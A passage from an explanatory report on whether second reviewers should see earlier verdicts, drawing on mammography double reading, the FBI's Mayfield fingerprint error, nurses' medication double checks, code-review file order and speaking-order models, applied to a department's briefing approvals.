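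Unanimous mistakes can be serious. In one case of invasive melanoma, 7 of the 16 visible panels settled on a class less serious than invasive cancer, two of them unanimously. Third reviewers felt more confident when they agreed with both earlier doctors, by an average of 0.56 points on a six-point scale. That difference is sizeable because nearly 90% of ratings were 4, 5 or 6. It doesn't prove that seeing the earlier diagnoses raised their confidence, since an easy biopsy would produce both agreement and confidence.

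### When every disagreement leads to a recall

*Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015) covers 87,487 mammograms from the south of the Netherlands. Second readers could see the first reader's decision in alternate months. This is a stronger design than the English comparison by Cooper and colleagues, in which most centres used only one setting. The programme recalled every woman about whom the two readers disagreed.

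| Outcome | First verdict hidden | First verdict visible |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Healthy women recalled | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 screens | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Share of known cancers that screening detected | 83% | 76% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22% | 23% |

The difference in programme sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the difference in cancers per 1,000 screens was not (p = 0.14). The researchers estimate that blind reading would find 0.9 more cancers per 1,000 women and lead to 4.4 more recalls. That is about one extra cancer for every five extra recalls, close to the programme's usual yield, so the additional objections were not noticeably worse than the others.

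Blind reading also led to more biopsies of healthy tissue. Benign needle biopsies guided by ultrasound rose from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 screens, and those guided by X-ray rose from 4.7 to 5.9.

Blind reading was associated with slightly fewer recalls in England and more in the Netherlands. The rules for combining verdicts can explain much of this difference. In England, when a second reader followed a visible recall, the case usually did not go to an arbiter, who might have cancelled the recall. Under the Dutch rule, the first reader's objection was enough for a recall, so a second reader could change the outcome only by recalling a woman whom the first reader had cleared.

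Visible reading could therefore lower the Dutch recall rate only if second readers objected less often after seeing an approval, or if first readers recalled fewer women in the months when a colleague would see their decisions. The totals can't distinguish between these explanations. If first readers behaved the same way throughout, the Dutch results are evidence that visible approvals suppress objections, an effect that barely appeared in the English data. Dutch readers may have had more reason to hold back, because a lone objection led to a recall without review by an arbiter.

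A third radiologist later judged the disagreements in a largely overlapping set of 84,927 mammograms to estimate the effect arbitration would have had. The first two readers had disagreed on 57% of recalls when the second read blind and on 29% when the second could see the first's verdict.

| Reading | What happens to disagreements | Women recalled | Share of known cancers detected | Recalled women who had cancer |
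|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | All recalled | 3.4% | 83.2% | 22.3% |
| Blind | Third reader decides | 2.2% | 76.0% | 31.2% |
| Visible | All recalled | 2.8% | 76.0% | 23.2% |
| Visible | Third reader decides | 2.3% | 72.7% | 27.5% |

Arbitration would have cancelled all of the gain in sensitivity from blind reading, because the third reader dismissed some correct objections along with many mistaken ones. But blind reading with arbitration would have detected 76% of cancers, the same as visible reading without arbitration, while recalling 2.2% of women instead of 2.8%. The programme could have used the extra disagreements from blind reading either to find more cancers or to recall fewer women.

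A more selective rule might preserve more of both benefits. In *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues considered sending a third reader only the disputed findings of low suspicion, which readers had marked as needing more images before anyone could judge them. This lowered the recall rate but not cancer detection or sensitivity, under both blind and visible reading. A department could similarly let a firm objection stop a briefing and send tentative objections to a deputy secretary.

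Dutch practice has since changed. According to Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, one of the two radiologists now rereads a disputed mammogram, and whether the woman is recalled may then depend on a third radiologist.

### Hiding a technologist's warning

In the Dutch breast screening programme, the technologist who takes the X-rays also looks for signs of cancer. If the technologist has marked something suspicious, the radiologist who opens the images gets a visual and audible alert. Geertse, Setz-Pels and colleagues tested whether radiologists do better without this alert in *Added Value of Prereading Screening Mammograms for Breast Cancer by Radiologic Technologists*. Between 2017 and 2019 the programme hid the alerts in alternate months, for 53,291 of 109,596 women. Two radiologists still read each mammogram without seeing each other's verdicts, and a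 third settled their disagreements.

The programme recalled 2.1% of women when it hid the technologists' warnings from radiologists and 2.4% when it showed them. It found cancer at almost the same rate, 6.5 and 6.4 per 1,000 women. Of the women recalled, 30.6% had cancer when the warnings were hidden and 26.2% when they were shown. Hiding the earlier opinion lowered recalls here, unlike in the comparison of second readers. This is probably because a warning is an objection, which could prompt a radiologist to recall a woman they would otherwise have cleared. Tanya Geertse told Diagnostic Imaging that technologists sometimes give too many warnings and that extra information can make radiologists more insecure (Lorenz, 2021, *Prereading of Screening Mammograms by Technologists May Not Improve Interpretation*).

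But the programme hid the warnings only temporarily. Every six weeks, a supervising radiologist reviewed the cases in which a technologist had raised a warning and the radiologists had not recalled the woman. In the hidden group, supervisors reviewed 900 such cases and recalled 51 women, 19 of whom had cancer. In the visible group, the same kind of review led to only two recalls and found one cancer.

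Without those later reviews, the hidden group would have had 330 detected cancers (6.2 per 1,000 women) instead of 349. The warnings contained information that the radiologists lacked, so discarding them would have been a mistake. The reviews used this information and still avoided many unnecessary recalls, but some women with cancer had to wait for the next session. The study had no data on cancers that appeared between screening rounds, so it can't show which arrangement, if either, missed more of them.

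### The Mayfield fingerprint

Fingerprint laboratories also choose what to show a second examiner. In March 2004 the FBI Laboratory identified Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, as the source of a fingerprint from a bag of detonators found near the site of the Madrid train bombings. A second examiner verified the match and a unit chief reviewed it, both knowing the first examiner's conclusion. The FBI arrested Mayfield and held him for 14 days, until Spanish police matched the print to another man, Ouhnane Daoud.

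A panel of outside experts concluded that knowledge of the first result had "tainted" the later examinations. The US Department of Justice's own watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, investigated for longer and was less certain. Its *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, a chapter of its 2006 report on the case, found no sign that the verifier had rushed or merely signed off on the match. The verifier had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints and did not depend on the first examiner for assignments or promotion. But the verifier declined an interview and had left no notes. The unit chief admitted that respect for the two colleagues had biased the later review, though that review wasn't a formal verification.

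The investigators gave weight to the fact that Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed expert from outside the FBI, had made the same mistake. This is good evidence that the error could happen without pressure from colleagues. It is weaker evidence against anchoring, because Moses evidently knew the FBI's conclusion. In a later presentation, he described the moment when "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

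A blind verifier might also have misidentified Mayfield. Up to ten features of the print matched the positions of features on Mayfield's finger, which the investigators considered extremely unusual. The FBI had found him by searching a very large database for the most similar prints, and such a search is likely to turn up the innocent person whose print is hardest to distinguish from the true source's. Two examiners can both misjudge a print like that without influencing each other.

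The examiners also let Mayfield's print affect how they read the blurred crime-scene print. They marked 15 points of agreement, but five of those points matched nothing on Daoud's finger. Hiding the first verdict would not have prevented this, because every examiner has to see both prints. The FBI Laboratory now requires examiners to record what they can see in the crime-scene print before they look at a suspect's.

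Even so, the investigators thought the old verification procedure might be a weak check. FBI examiners told them that a second examiner very rarely refused to confirm a match. The unit chief had not had to resolve any such dispute since 2001, while the unit had made thousands of identifications. The investigators recognised that first examiners may have been careful because they knew someone would check their work, but also that the second check might not be screening out many errors.

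### Clues that reveal a hidden verdict

By 2011 the FBI Laboratory had introduced blind verification for some of its work. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2011) describes how the Laboratory tried to keep the second examiner from guessing the first examiner's result.

If a laboratory sends only matches for verification, the verifier can infer the first examiner's conclusion. One proposal was to mix in decoys, so that a blind verifier might receive a set of prints in which nobody had found a match, but staff found realistic decoys difficult and slow to create. The laboratory instead chose to blind-verify cases in which it had reached a conclusion about only one print, whether a match, an exclusion or inconclusive. The verifier therefore receives real cases with different results. The laboratory also verifies single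 matches in the ordinary way, with the second examiner knowing the first conclusion.

The laboratory also removed smaller clues. A supervisor chooses a blind verifier from a different team, who is less likely to have overheard colleagues discussing the case. The verifier gets one unmarked photograph of the crime-scene print and no images from the database search, since these could suggest that the computer had found a match. Examiners told the investigators they couldn't guess the earlier conclusion. This suggests the concealment worked, but it doesn't show whether blind verification caught more errors.

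In the department's approval chain, the clue is more obvious. An objection sends the draft back, so the lawyer can infer the analyst's approval from receiving the draft, even if the cover sheet is blank. To hide the verdict in a sequential review, the department would have to forward at least some drafts to which the analyst had objected, and the lawyer would spend time on text that someone was about to rewrite. Blind parallel review avoids this problem because the lawyer receives the draft before the analyst has reached a verdict.

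### Settling the extra disagreements

Suppose the analyst and the lawyer check 1,000 factual claims, of which 100 are wrong. As in the earlier example, each independently finds 80% of the wrong claims and objects to 5% of the sound ones. Working blind, they disagree about 118 claims, of which 32 are wrong. If the lawyer instead sees the analyst's verdicts and copies them half the time, they disagree about only 59 claims, of which 16 are wrong. Copying halves the number of disagreements, but it also raises the number of wrong claims that both reviewers approve from 4 to 12.

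Blind review is worth this extra work only if the department settles disputes well. Under blind review, both reviewers object to 64 of the 100 wrong claims. If someone checks the sources and settles all 118 disputes correctly, the department catches 96 of the errors and drops nearly all the false objections. But if the lawyer outranks the analyst and always wins, the department catches 80 errors and raises 45 false objections, the same as if the lawyer had reviewed the claims alone.

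The FBI Laboratory's procedure shows how hard it is to protect a dissenting examiner. Examiners who disagree first exchange notes and discuss the case. If they still disagree, the dispute goes up through several levels of management and can end with a special scientific board. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General had recommended a full examination by new examiners, because one of the original pair might be "talked into" agreeing. The laboratory kept the discussions, but if a dispute ends in an identification, someone who took no part in it must reach the same conclusion in a blind verification.

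### A private verdict, then disclosure

Kerr and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. Each doctor would first give a blind diagnosis, and the doctors would then discuss the case if they disagreed. In the department, the analyst and the lawyer would each file a verdict with a list of specific objections. They would then exchange lists, check the disputed points and record any change of mind with a reason. The lawyer couldn't copy the analyst's verdict while it was hidden, but could later learn that the analyst couldn't find the study in footnote 12.

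The Dutch screening programme has adopted a version of this for technologists' warnings. Radiologists now interpret the images first, then see any warning and may change their decision. Lorenz reports Geertse as saying that research still had to show whether the new order produced better results. The 19 cancers found in the six-weekly reviews are encouraging, but supervisors made the decisions in those reviews. A radiologist who has just approved a mammogram may be less willing to reverse that verdict than someone seeing the images for the first time.

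The Mayfield case gives a reason to worry about this. In April 2004, weeks before the arrest, Spanish police sent the FBI a report indicating that they did not accept the match. Two of the FBI examiners looked at the prints again and repeated their conclusion without first asking why the Spanish police disagreed. The laboratory told colleagues it was "absolutely confident". The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thought the laboratory should have found out the full basis for the disagreement and then given the prints to an examiner who had not yet taken a position. Under a private-verdict system, every reviewer has taken a position before the discussion starts, so the department would need a new reviewer for important disputes.

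Evidence on when to disclose an earlier verdict is limited. According to Gommers, radiologists in the Danish capital region look at marks from an AI system only after evaluating the images themselves. Cancer detection there rose after the system was introduced, but the system also changed how many radiologists read each mammogram, so the rise can't be credited to the order of viewing. In an experiment, Gommers compared showing such marks immediately with showing them only when the radiologist asked, and found no significant difference in accuracy or reading time. However, both groups saw the system's overall suspicion score as soon as they opened the images, so the experiment didn't test a blind first reading.

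The order is also easy to get wrong. Most of the doctors in the study by Kerr and colleagues said that, as consultants, they read the first opinion after viewing the slides but before finalising their own diagnosis. They can form an independent view this way, but there is no record of it. If a doctor's impression changes on reading the first report, nobody can later tell whether the report supplied a missing fact or made disagreement uncomfortable.

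A department that keeps both the private and the final verdicts can check whether reviewers are dropping valid objections. Suppose the lawyer privately objects to 40 claims that the analyst approved, then withdraws 30 of the objections after discussion. The department could recheck a sample of those 30 claims against the original sources. If nearly all the claims are sound, the discussion is removing false objections. If many are wrong, the lawyer is giving way too easily, and the department should send such disputes to someone else.

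## Do staff check independently when told to?

A first reviewer who shares their verdict can influence the second reviewer. Many hospitals try to prevent this by requiring two nurses to check certain medicines independently before a patient receives them. When researchers watched nurses in a children's hospital with such a rule, about 1% of the required checks were independent.

### Independent and primed checks at the bedside

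Suppose a doctor orders 5 units of insulin and a nurse draws up 50 by mistake. In an independent check, a second nurse reads the order, examines the vial and syringe without being told what they should contain, and only then compares findings with the first nurse. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The second nurse then expects 5 units and may not notice that the syringe holds 50.

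Pfeiffer and colleagues would drop the term "primed check", since comparing a label with an order always involves some priming. They would rather describe how each procedure limits the influence of expectations. For example, a nurse could read an infusion pump's rate from right to left, which makes it harder to see the expected number instead of the real one.

### What nurses did in a Sydney hospital

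Johanna Westbrook and colleagues report the observations in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020). Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children on nine wards. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared it with the patient's records. Hospital policy told nurses not to share details of the medicine before or during a check, and included a flow chart of each nurse's role. For the 3,563 doses that required an independent double check, the observers recorded:

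| Type of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The observers classed a check as primed if the nurses shared information at even one step. The primed group therefore includes some nearly independent checks, and the study couldn't test whether the amount of priming mattered.

Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses when they double-checked and 71 when they didn't. An error was any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except in timing. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study therefore found no benefit from primed checks, but a moderate one remains possible.

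For another 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk medicines, a double check was optional. Nurses double-checked 416 of them, and all but seven of those checks were also primed. Double-checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the others, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower. Nurses may have asked for help when something seemed wrong, which would give the second nurse a specific concern to check. But the difference between optional and mandatory checks could be due to chance, since the range of uncertainty for mandatory checks includes a 29% reduction.

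### Why independent checks become primed

Many hospitals tell nurses to check independently without explaining how. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts. Of these, 63% required independent checks, but only 26% explained how to do a double check or why independence mattered. One hospital medication safety officer told the researchers that nurses tend to ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?"

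Clearer instructions are unlikely to be enough, because the Sydney hospital's were already clear. Its policy also required the second nurse to check in the first nurse's presence, which makes it easy for the two to talk. Many nurses also don't see independence as the point of a double check. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential, and three quarters preferred to check together.

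A second nurse can also be hard to find. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don't Do It Again* (2024) describes a children's intensive care unit where the computer locked until a second nurse signed. Finding one took 7.5 minutes on average and sometimes 32. A nurse who has pulled a colleague away from another patient has good reason to save time by telling the colleague what is in the syringe.

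In *Identifying barriers and enablers for a robust independent second check of medication*, 29 intensive care nurses in the UK described similar pressures. Those working in side rooms struggled to get a colleague's attention, and one spoke of banging on the window. Some prepared medicines and had them checked early, although the prescription might change before the patient received the dose. Morning medicines were due at 6am, so many nurses needed a checker at the same time. When the drug was familiar, a nurse might just say that it was another infusion of propofol, and the colleague would agree. Another nurse said, "I would not question the dose too much if it is not my patient."

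The same nurses said they checked more thoroughly when a dose needed a calculation. Yet the article cites an observational study by Alsulami and colleagues (2014) in which nurses double-checked only 30% of calculations, even though a calculation, like a pill count, is easy to repeat independently.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that reminders, training with feedback and barcode-based audits had all raised adherence, though the evidence was limited. They caution that studies often measure adherence by whether a second check is on record, which doesn't show whether that check was independent. Similarly, the cover sheet in the earlier example would show two sets of initials even if the analyst had handed over the briefing and said, "The citations are fine, just look at the legal section."

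### Do independent checks catch more errors?

The Sydney study recorded too few independent checks to show whether they work. A randomised trial published in *BMJ Quality & Safety* in March 2026 tested them in simulations with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes it as the first study to test whether independence improves error detection. Each pair of nurses did both single checks and independent double checks, in random order. The trial included 640 chances to detect a planted error.

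The last column below shows what two nurses would find if each performed as well as a nurse checking alone and their misses were independent.

| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check | Prediction for two independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |

Double checks caught significantly more errors overall, but took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. They missed 22% of errors, compared with 34% for single checks. This reduced misses by about a third, whereas two independent checks would have reduced them by two thirds.

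Some of the gap between 77.7% and 89% probably arises because both nurses found the same errors hard. In an earlier simulation by Douglass and colleagues (2018), reported by ISMP, single checks caught 54% of wrong vials but only 9% of wrong doses. Pfeiffer and colleagues explain that nurses could spot the wrong vial by comparing labels but needed their own medical knowledge to recognise the wrong dose. If the errors in the 2026 trial varied in difficulty as much as these two, the formula for shared misses would lower the prediction from 89% to about 84%.

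Social loafing could explain much of the rest. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors in pairs than alone. This refers to each nurse's own performance, since the pairs together found more errors than single nurses did. If each partner's detection rate fell by 10%, from 66.3% to about 60%, the prediction for the pair would fall further, to about 79%, which is close to the 77.7% observed. But the trial measured loafing only in first checkers, so it isn't evidence that second checkers also did worse.

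Experienced nurses came within four percentage points of the prediction for two independent checks, and they could have fallen short simply because some errors are harder to catch than others. Early-career nurses gained nothing from a double check. The apparent drop from 73% to 67% could be due to chance, and it almost disappeared after adjustment. If the drop was real, errors that are hard for both nurses to catch can't explain it, because a pair should do as well as one nurse even if both miss exactly the same errors.

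The clearest evidence of loafing also comes from early-career nurses. Their detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they checked first in a pair. If they found 73% of errors alone, they found about 58% as first checkers. In the experiments by Cymek and Bertović, by contrast, first reviewers who expected a second check worked as hard as people working alone. A new nurse may have more reason to rely on the second check, especially if the colleague is more senior. Nurses in the trial also said that independent checks did not reflect routine practice, so the unfamiliar procedure may have distracted the newer nurses.

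A pair can also let through an error that one of them noticed. In the simulation by Douglass and colleagues, some inexperienced nurses suspected an error, but a more experienced second nurse talked them out of acting on it. An independent check doesn't prevent this if the nurses have to agree afterwards and one defers to the other.

The 2026 trial compared independent checks with single checks, not primed ones, so it can't show how much benefit hospitals lose when staff prime each other instead of checking independently. In the simulation by Douglass and colleagues, nurses who double-checked independently found both errors more often than those who primed each other. This is only weak evidence, because just 21 pairs did double checks and the researchers didn't randomly assign them to check independently or with priming.

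### The dispute over double-check policy

Koyama, Westbrook and colleagues reviewed 13 studies for *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) and found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm. They rated only three as good quality. Of those three, one found significantly fewer errors with double checks, one found no significant association, and one measured only how often nurses followed the rule.

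The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied within two months with *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, which argued that all seven studies that compared error rates favoured double checks, including both of the good ones. The two sides disagree partly about how to read the simulation by Douglass and colleagues, in which double checks caught 33% of wrong doses, compared with 9% for single checks, and 100% of wrong vials, compared with 54%. The differences are large, but the samples were so small that the true effects could be slight. The single-check and double-check groups also handled different drugs, and nurses may be more careful with insulin than with a sedative.

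ISMP's count of seven favourable studies makes the evidence look stronger than it is. One study counted errors in double-checked doses from nurses' anonymous reports but errors in single-checked doses from medical records, which probably made double checks look better. In another, a larger share of errors reached the patient after a double check (9 of 10) than after a single check (16 of 23).

ISMP's better argument is that hospitals should use double checks only for a few tasks where an error would do the most harm, and should consider stronger safeguards such as barcode scanning first. Nurses who must double-check too many medicines won't have time to do it properly. Only two of the reviewed studies tested such selective use, so the review is weak evidence against it.

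But ISMP probably overestimates how many errors the checks themselves catch. It says in its guidance that they can detect up to 95% of errors, which would reduce a 10% error rate to 0.5%. That figure comes from pharmacy studies, and the same guidance also cites much lower results. In one simulation, a second nurse using a checklist caught only 15% of wrong-patient errors, or 80% if the checklist prompted the nurse to verify the patient's identity. If a second check removed only a third of the remaining errors, as in the 2026 trial, a 10% error rate would fall to about 7%.

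Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks, mainly because of the time they take, and to let nurses decide when they need one. In the Sydney study, each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, which added up to about 133 hours a day across the hospital. The intensive care unit described by Patient Safety Solutions replaced double checks of high-risk medicines with single checks and saw no increase in reported medication events. Reports miss many errors, so this is only weak evidence that the change was safe. Nurses' support for single checks rose from 59% to 94%.

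ISMP and Westbrook both want fewer double checks, but ISMP wants hospitals to choose which tasks need one, while Westbrook would leave more to the nurse. The lower error rate with optional checks in Sydney somewhat supports Westbrook, but those checks were mostly for lower-risk medicines, and ISMP is concerned with the most dangerous ones. All 82 English policies required double checks for controlled drugs such as opioids, and Halligan and colleagues note that these checks also help prevent theft and misuse.

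An English research programme, described in *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026), plans a trial run of single checks in six clinical services, excluding cancer care. A single check will become the default, and newly qualified nurses will be able to ask a colleague about a specific point, such as a complex calculation, without handing over the whole check. Observers will record medication errors before and after the change. The study has no control group and mainly tests whether hospitals can make the switch, so evidence on whether single checks are as safe as current practice will have to come from the randomised trial planned to follow it.

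## Does changing the order of review help?

Nurses often don't check independently when told to, but software can change the order of a review without relying on anyone's discipline. A department could give the analyst and the lawyer the same briefings in different orders, so that they aren't both tired when they reach the same one. It could have them start at different places in a long briefing, so that they don't both skim the annex. Or it could ask junior officials for their verdicts before senior ones, so that the juniors have no senior verdict to defer to. These changes address different problems, so evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

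### Reading a batch in a different order

In English breast screening, two readers examine each batch of mammograms, normally in the same order. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the protocol for a trial of a different arrangement, points out that any loss of vigilance would then affect both readers when they read the same women's mammograms.

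Suppose each reader misses 10% of the cancers in the first half of a batch and 30% in the second half. If both read in the same order, they both miss 1% of the cancers in the first half and 9% in the second, or 5% overall. If one reads the batch backwards, each woman has one reader who is still fresh, and both readers miss only 3% of the cancers (0.1 × 0.3). This is lower than the 4% expected from multiplying their average miss rates (0.2 × 0.2), because each reader misses fewer cancers in the half where the other misses more.

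Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, report the trial, which involved 360 readers at 46 centres. For each batch, software randomly chose whether the two readers would work in the same order or in opposite orders. The results for 1,194,147 women were almost identical:

| Outcome | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
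| Women with cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Cases on which the readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

The researchers designed the trial to detect an increase of 5 cancers found per 10,000 women. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2 fewer to 4 more, so a benefit of that size is unlikely.

The most likely explanation is that there was no fatigue to correct. A reader was about as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th woman of a batch as in the first, but the recall rate fell from 6.4% of women at the start of a batch to 4.6% by the 40th. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) later also counted cancers that appeared within three years of screening, and found that readers' detection rates held steady over as many as 200 women without a long break, while false recalls declined.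 Readers seem to raise their threshold for recalling a woman as a session goes on.

Screening readers are specialists who set their own pace, and a batch of 40 takes them only 20 to 30 minutes. Officials who spend a whole afternoon on long briefings might tire more, so changing the order of review could still help them. Before trying it, a department should check whether its reviewers miss more errors late in the day.

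The trial doesn't test anchoring, because reversing a batch changes when the second reader sees a woman's images but not whether they can see the first reader's verdict. Cooper and colleagues' comparison of blind and visible reading in the same programme addresses that question. Anchoring could still have hidden a benefit from reversing the order, since a fresh second reader who copies a tired colleague catches nothing extra. That doesn't seem to have happened, because the detection rates were again 0.88% and 0.87% at the 16 centres whose systems hid the first verdict.

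### Starting at a different place in the document

Software reviewers usually see the files in a proposed change listed alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 219,476 sets of changes to Java projects and found that files further down the list received fewer comments. The pattern held after adjusting for the number of lines changed and whether the file was a test, but the later files might still have needed fewer comments for other reasons.

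They therefore ran an experiment in which 106 participants, mostly software developers, reviewed five short files. The first and last files each contained one defect, and the researchers randomly assigned which defect went where. One was a condition that didn't cover a case described in the documentation. Participants found it 61% of the time when it was in the first file and 36% when it was in the last, a 64% reduction in the odds of finding it. The other was a missing command that let the program run on into the wrong instructions. Participants found it 52% of the time in the first file and 43% in the last, a difference that could be due to chance.

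Of the 50 participants who found exactly one of the two defects, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. Participants also had the first file on screen for longer than the last, an average of 8.6 minutes compared with 6.1. Yet more than 70% said that a defect's position had not affected whether they found it, so reviewers may not notice their attention fading.

*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), a larger follow-up, used project records instead of an experiment. It counted a file as having a missed bug if the next set of changes to it included a fix, identified by words such as "fix" and "error" in developers' notes. Among 756,814 files, the share meeting this test rose from 56.7% for files listed first to 61.5% for files listed 30th. This only weakly supports the experiment. More than half of all files met the test, and some of the fixes may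 have had nothing to do with the earlier review. A file can also be 30th only in a large set of changes, so the rise may partly reflect the size of the change set.

Nobody in these studies tested pairs of reviewers who started at different places, but the experiment allows a rough estimate. Participants found 57% of the defects in the first file and 40% of those in the last. If two reviewers perform at those rates wherever they start, and their misses are otherwise independent, the pair would find:

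| Starting points | Defects in the first file | Defects in the last file | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start with the first file | 81% | 64% | 72% |
| One starts at each end | 74% | 74% | 74% |

Having reviewers start at opposite ends of the document hardly raises the total number of errors they find. It mainly shifts attention from the beginning to the end, which is worthwhile if the most harmful errors are near the end. The department's false citation, for example, might be in an annex that every reviewer reaches last.

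The estimate may be too optimistic for a briefing. Fregnan and colleagues deliberately avoided connections between the first and last files, but a briefing develops an argument, so a lawyer who starts with the annex may not know which figures matter. The lawyer could read the summary first and then work backwards through the sections. The department should also assign the starting points, because if each reviewer chose an end at random, both would start at the same end half the time.

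### Should the junior reviewer go first?

Going second seems to matter most when the second reviewer is less experienced than the first. In the Scottish screening service where second readers could look at the first opinion, de Vries and colleagues compared 11 readers in 81 pairings, covering 83,265 cases. Readers agreed more when the more experienced reader went first (the correlation between agreement and the gap in experience was about 0.4). Two readers who judge independently should agree about equally often in either order, but for four of the ten readers the researchers could test, agreement with the same partners differed significantly depending on who read first.

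Pairs that agreed more did not detect significantly more or fewer cancers, but the study had little chance of finding a difference, partly because some pairs had read so few cases that they would be expected to detect only about one cancer. De Vries and colleagues suggest that newly qualified readers could learn by reading second, with the first opinion visible. That may be good training, but seeing the first opinion makes the second review less independent, and new readers are the most likely to defer to it.

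Some courts have had their junior members speak or vote first. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) cites the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court that heard its lesser judges first in capital cases. Justices of the US Supreme Court also once voted in ascending order of seniority, reportedly to protect junior members from pressure. The reasoning is that a junior judge may suppress a doubt after hearing a senior one, but a senior judge who speaks last can still contradict the juniors.

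Ottaviani and Sørensen used a mathematical model to show that this can fail. The experts in their model resemble the people in the cascade models, except that some have more reliable clues than others, everyone knows which ones, and all want to appear well informed. An expert's statement is informative only if their clue could outweigh what earlier speakers have revealed.

Suppose a trainee, an analyst, a lawyer and a department head review a briefing that is initially as likely to be sound as flawed. Each has a clue about which it is, and their clues are right 63%, 64%, 74% and 83% of the time, respectively. These clues shift the odds by factors of about 1.7, 1.8, 2.8 and 5. The first three clues point to a sound briefing, and the head's points to a flawed one. Together, the three favourable clues are worth 8.3 to 1, which outweighs the head's 5 to 1, so the group should approve the briefing.

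If the officials speak in order from junior to senior, the trainee and the analyst approve, and the odds in favour reach 3 to 1. The lawyer would then approve even with an unfavourable clue, because a clue of strength 2.8 can't outweigh odds of 3 to 1, so the lawyer's approval gives the others no information. The head's unfavourable clue does outweigh those odds, and the group rejects the briefing. If the lawyer speaks after the head instead, the odds are 5 to 3 against the briefing when the lawyer's turn comes. The lawyer's clue is strong enough to change the result, so the others can infer from the lawyer's approval that the clue was favourable, and the group approves.

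With five or more experts of nearly equal ability, no speaking order always works, because a cascade starts as soon as the first two agree. In the basic model, having the experts answer without hearing each other solves the problem.

But blind statements can also fail when flaws are rare. Suppose 80% of briefings are sound and a junior official's clues are right 75% of the time. Evidence of a flaw at 3 to 1 can't outweigh initial odds of 4 to 1 that the briefing is sound, so a junior who cares only about looking accurate will approve every briefing, even when working blind. If a more able senior colleague has already objected, the odds are closer to even and the junior's clue can affect their verdict, so the senior colleague should speak first in this situation.

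In *Signal Qualities, Order of Decisions, and Informational Cascades*, Sasaki (2005) compared both orders in a laboratory. Groups of six students guessed which of two states was true, using private clues that were right between 55% and 80% of the time. Everyone knew how reliable each person's clue was.

| Result | Least reliable first | Most reliable first |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which everyone's guess matched their own clue | 58% | 20% |
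| Rounds in which people ignored their clues and all guessed wrong | 1.8% | 10% |
| Individual guesses that were right | 69.5% | 81.9% |

When the person with the best clue went first, the others usually benefited from copying that person's guess, so more individual guesses were right. But the later guesses then added little information to the first. A department that wants each official to be right as often as possible would therefore choose a different order from a department that wants to learn what each official has noticed.

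The best order also depends on how the verdicts are combined. For three jurors of different abilities who decide by majority, *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries* proves that the juror of middle ability should vote first, then the most able, then the least able. If the most able juror votes first, the others may follow, and if the most able juror votes last, the other two may already have settled the verdict. In an approval chain, a department head who goes last can always stop the briefing, so there is less reason to have them review earlier. The same paper shows that jurors of similar ability do better if they all vote at once.

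### Who should open the discussion?

A department that collects private verdicts before its reviewers meet must still decide who speaks first at the meeting. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this matters, using discussions at ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference. Reviewers had already submitted independent reviews and could read each other's. For 1,544 papers, chosen mainly because they were borderline, the researchers asked either the most positive or the most negative reviewer, picked at random, to start the online discussion. They later asked the reviewer at the other extreme to contribute, so that the same people would take part in either case.

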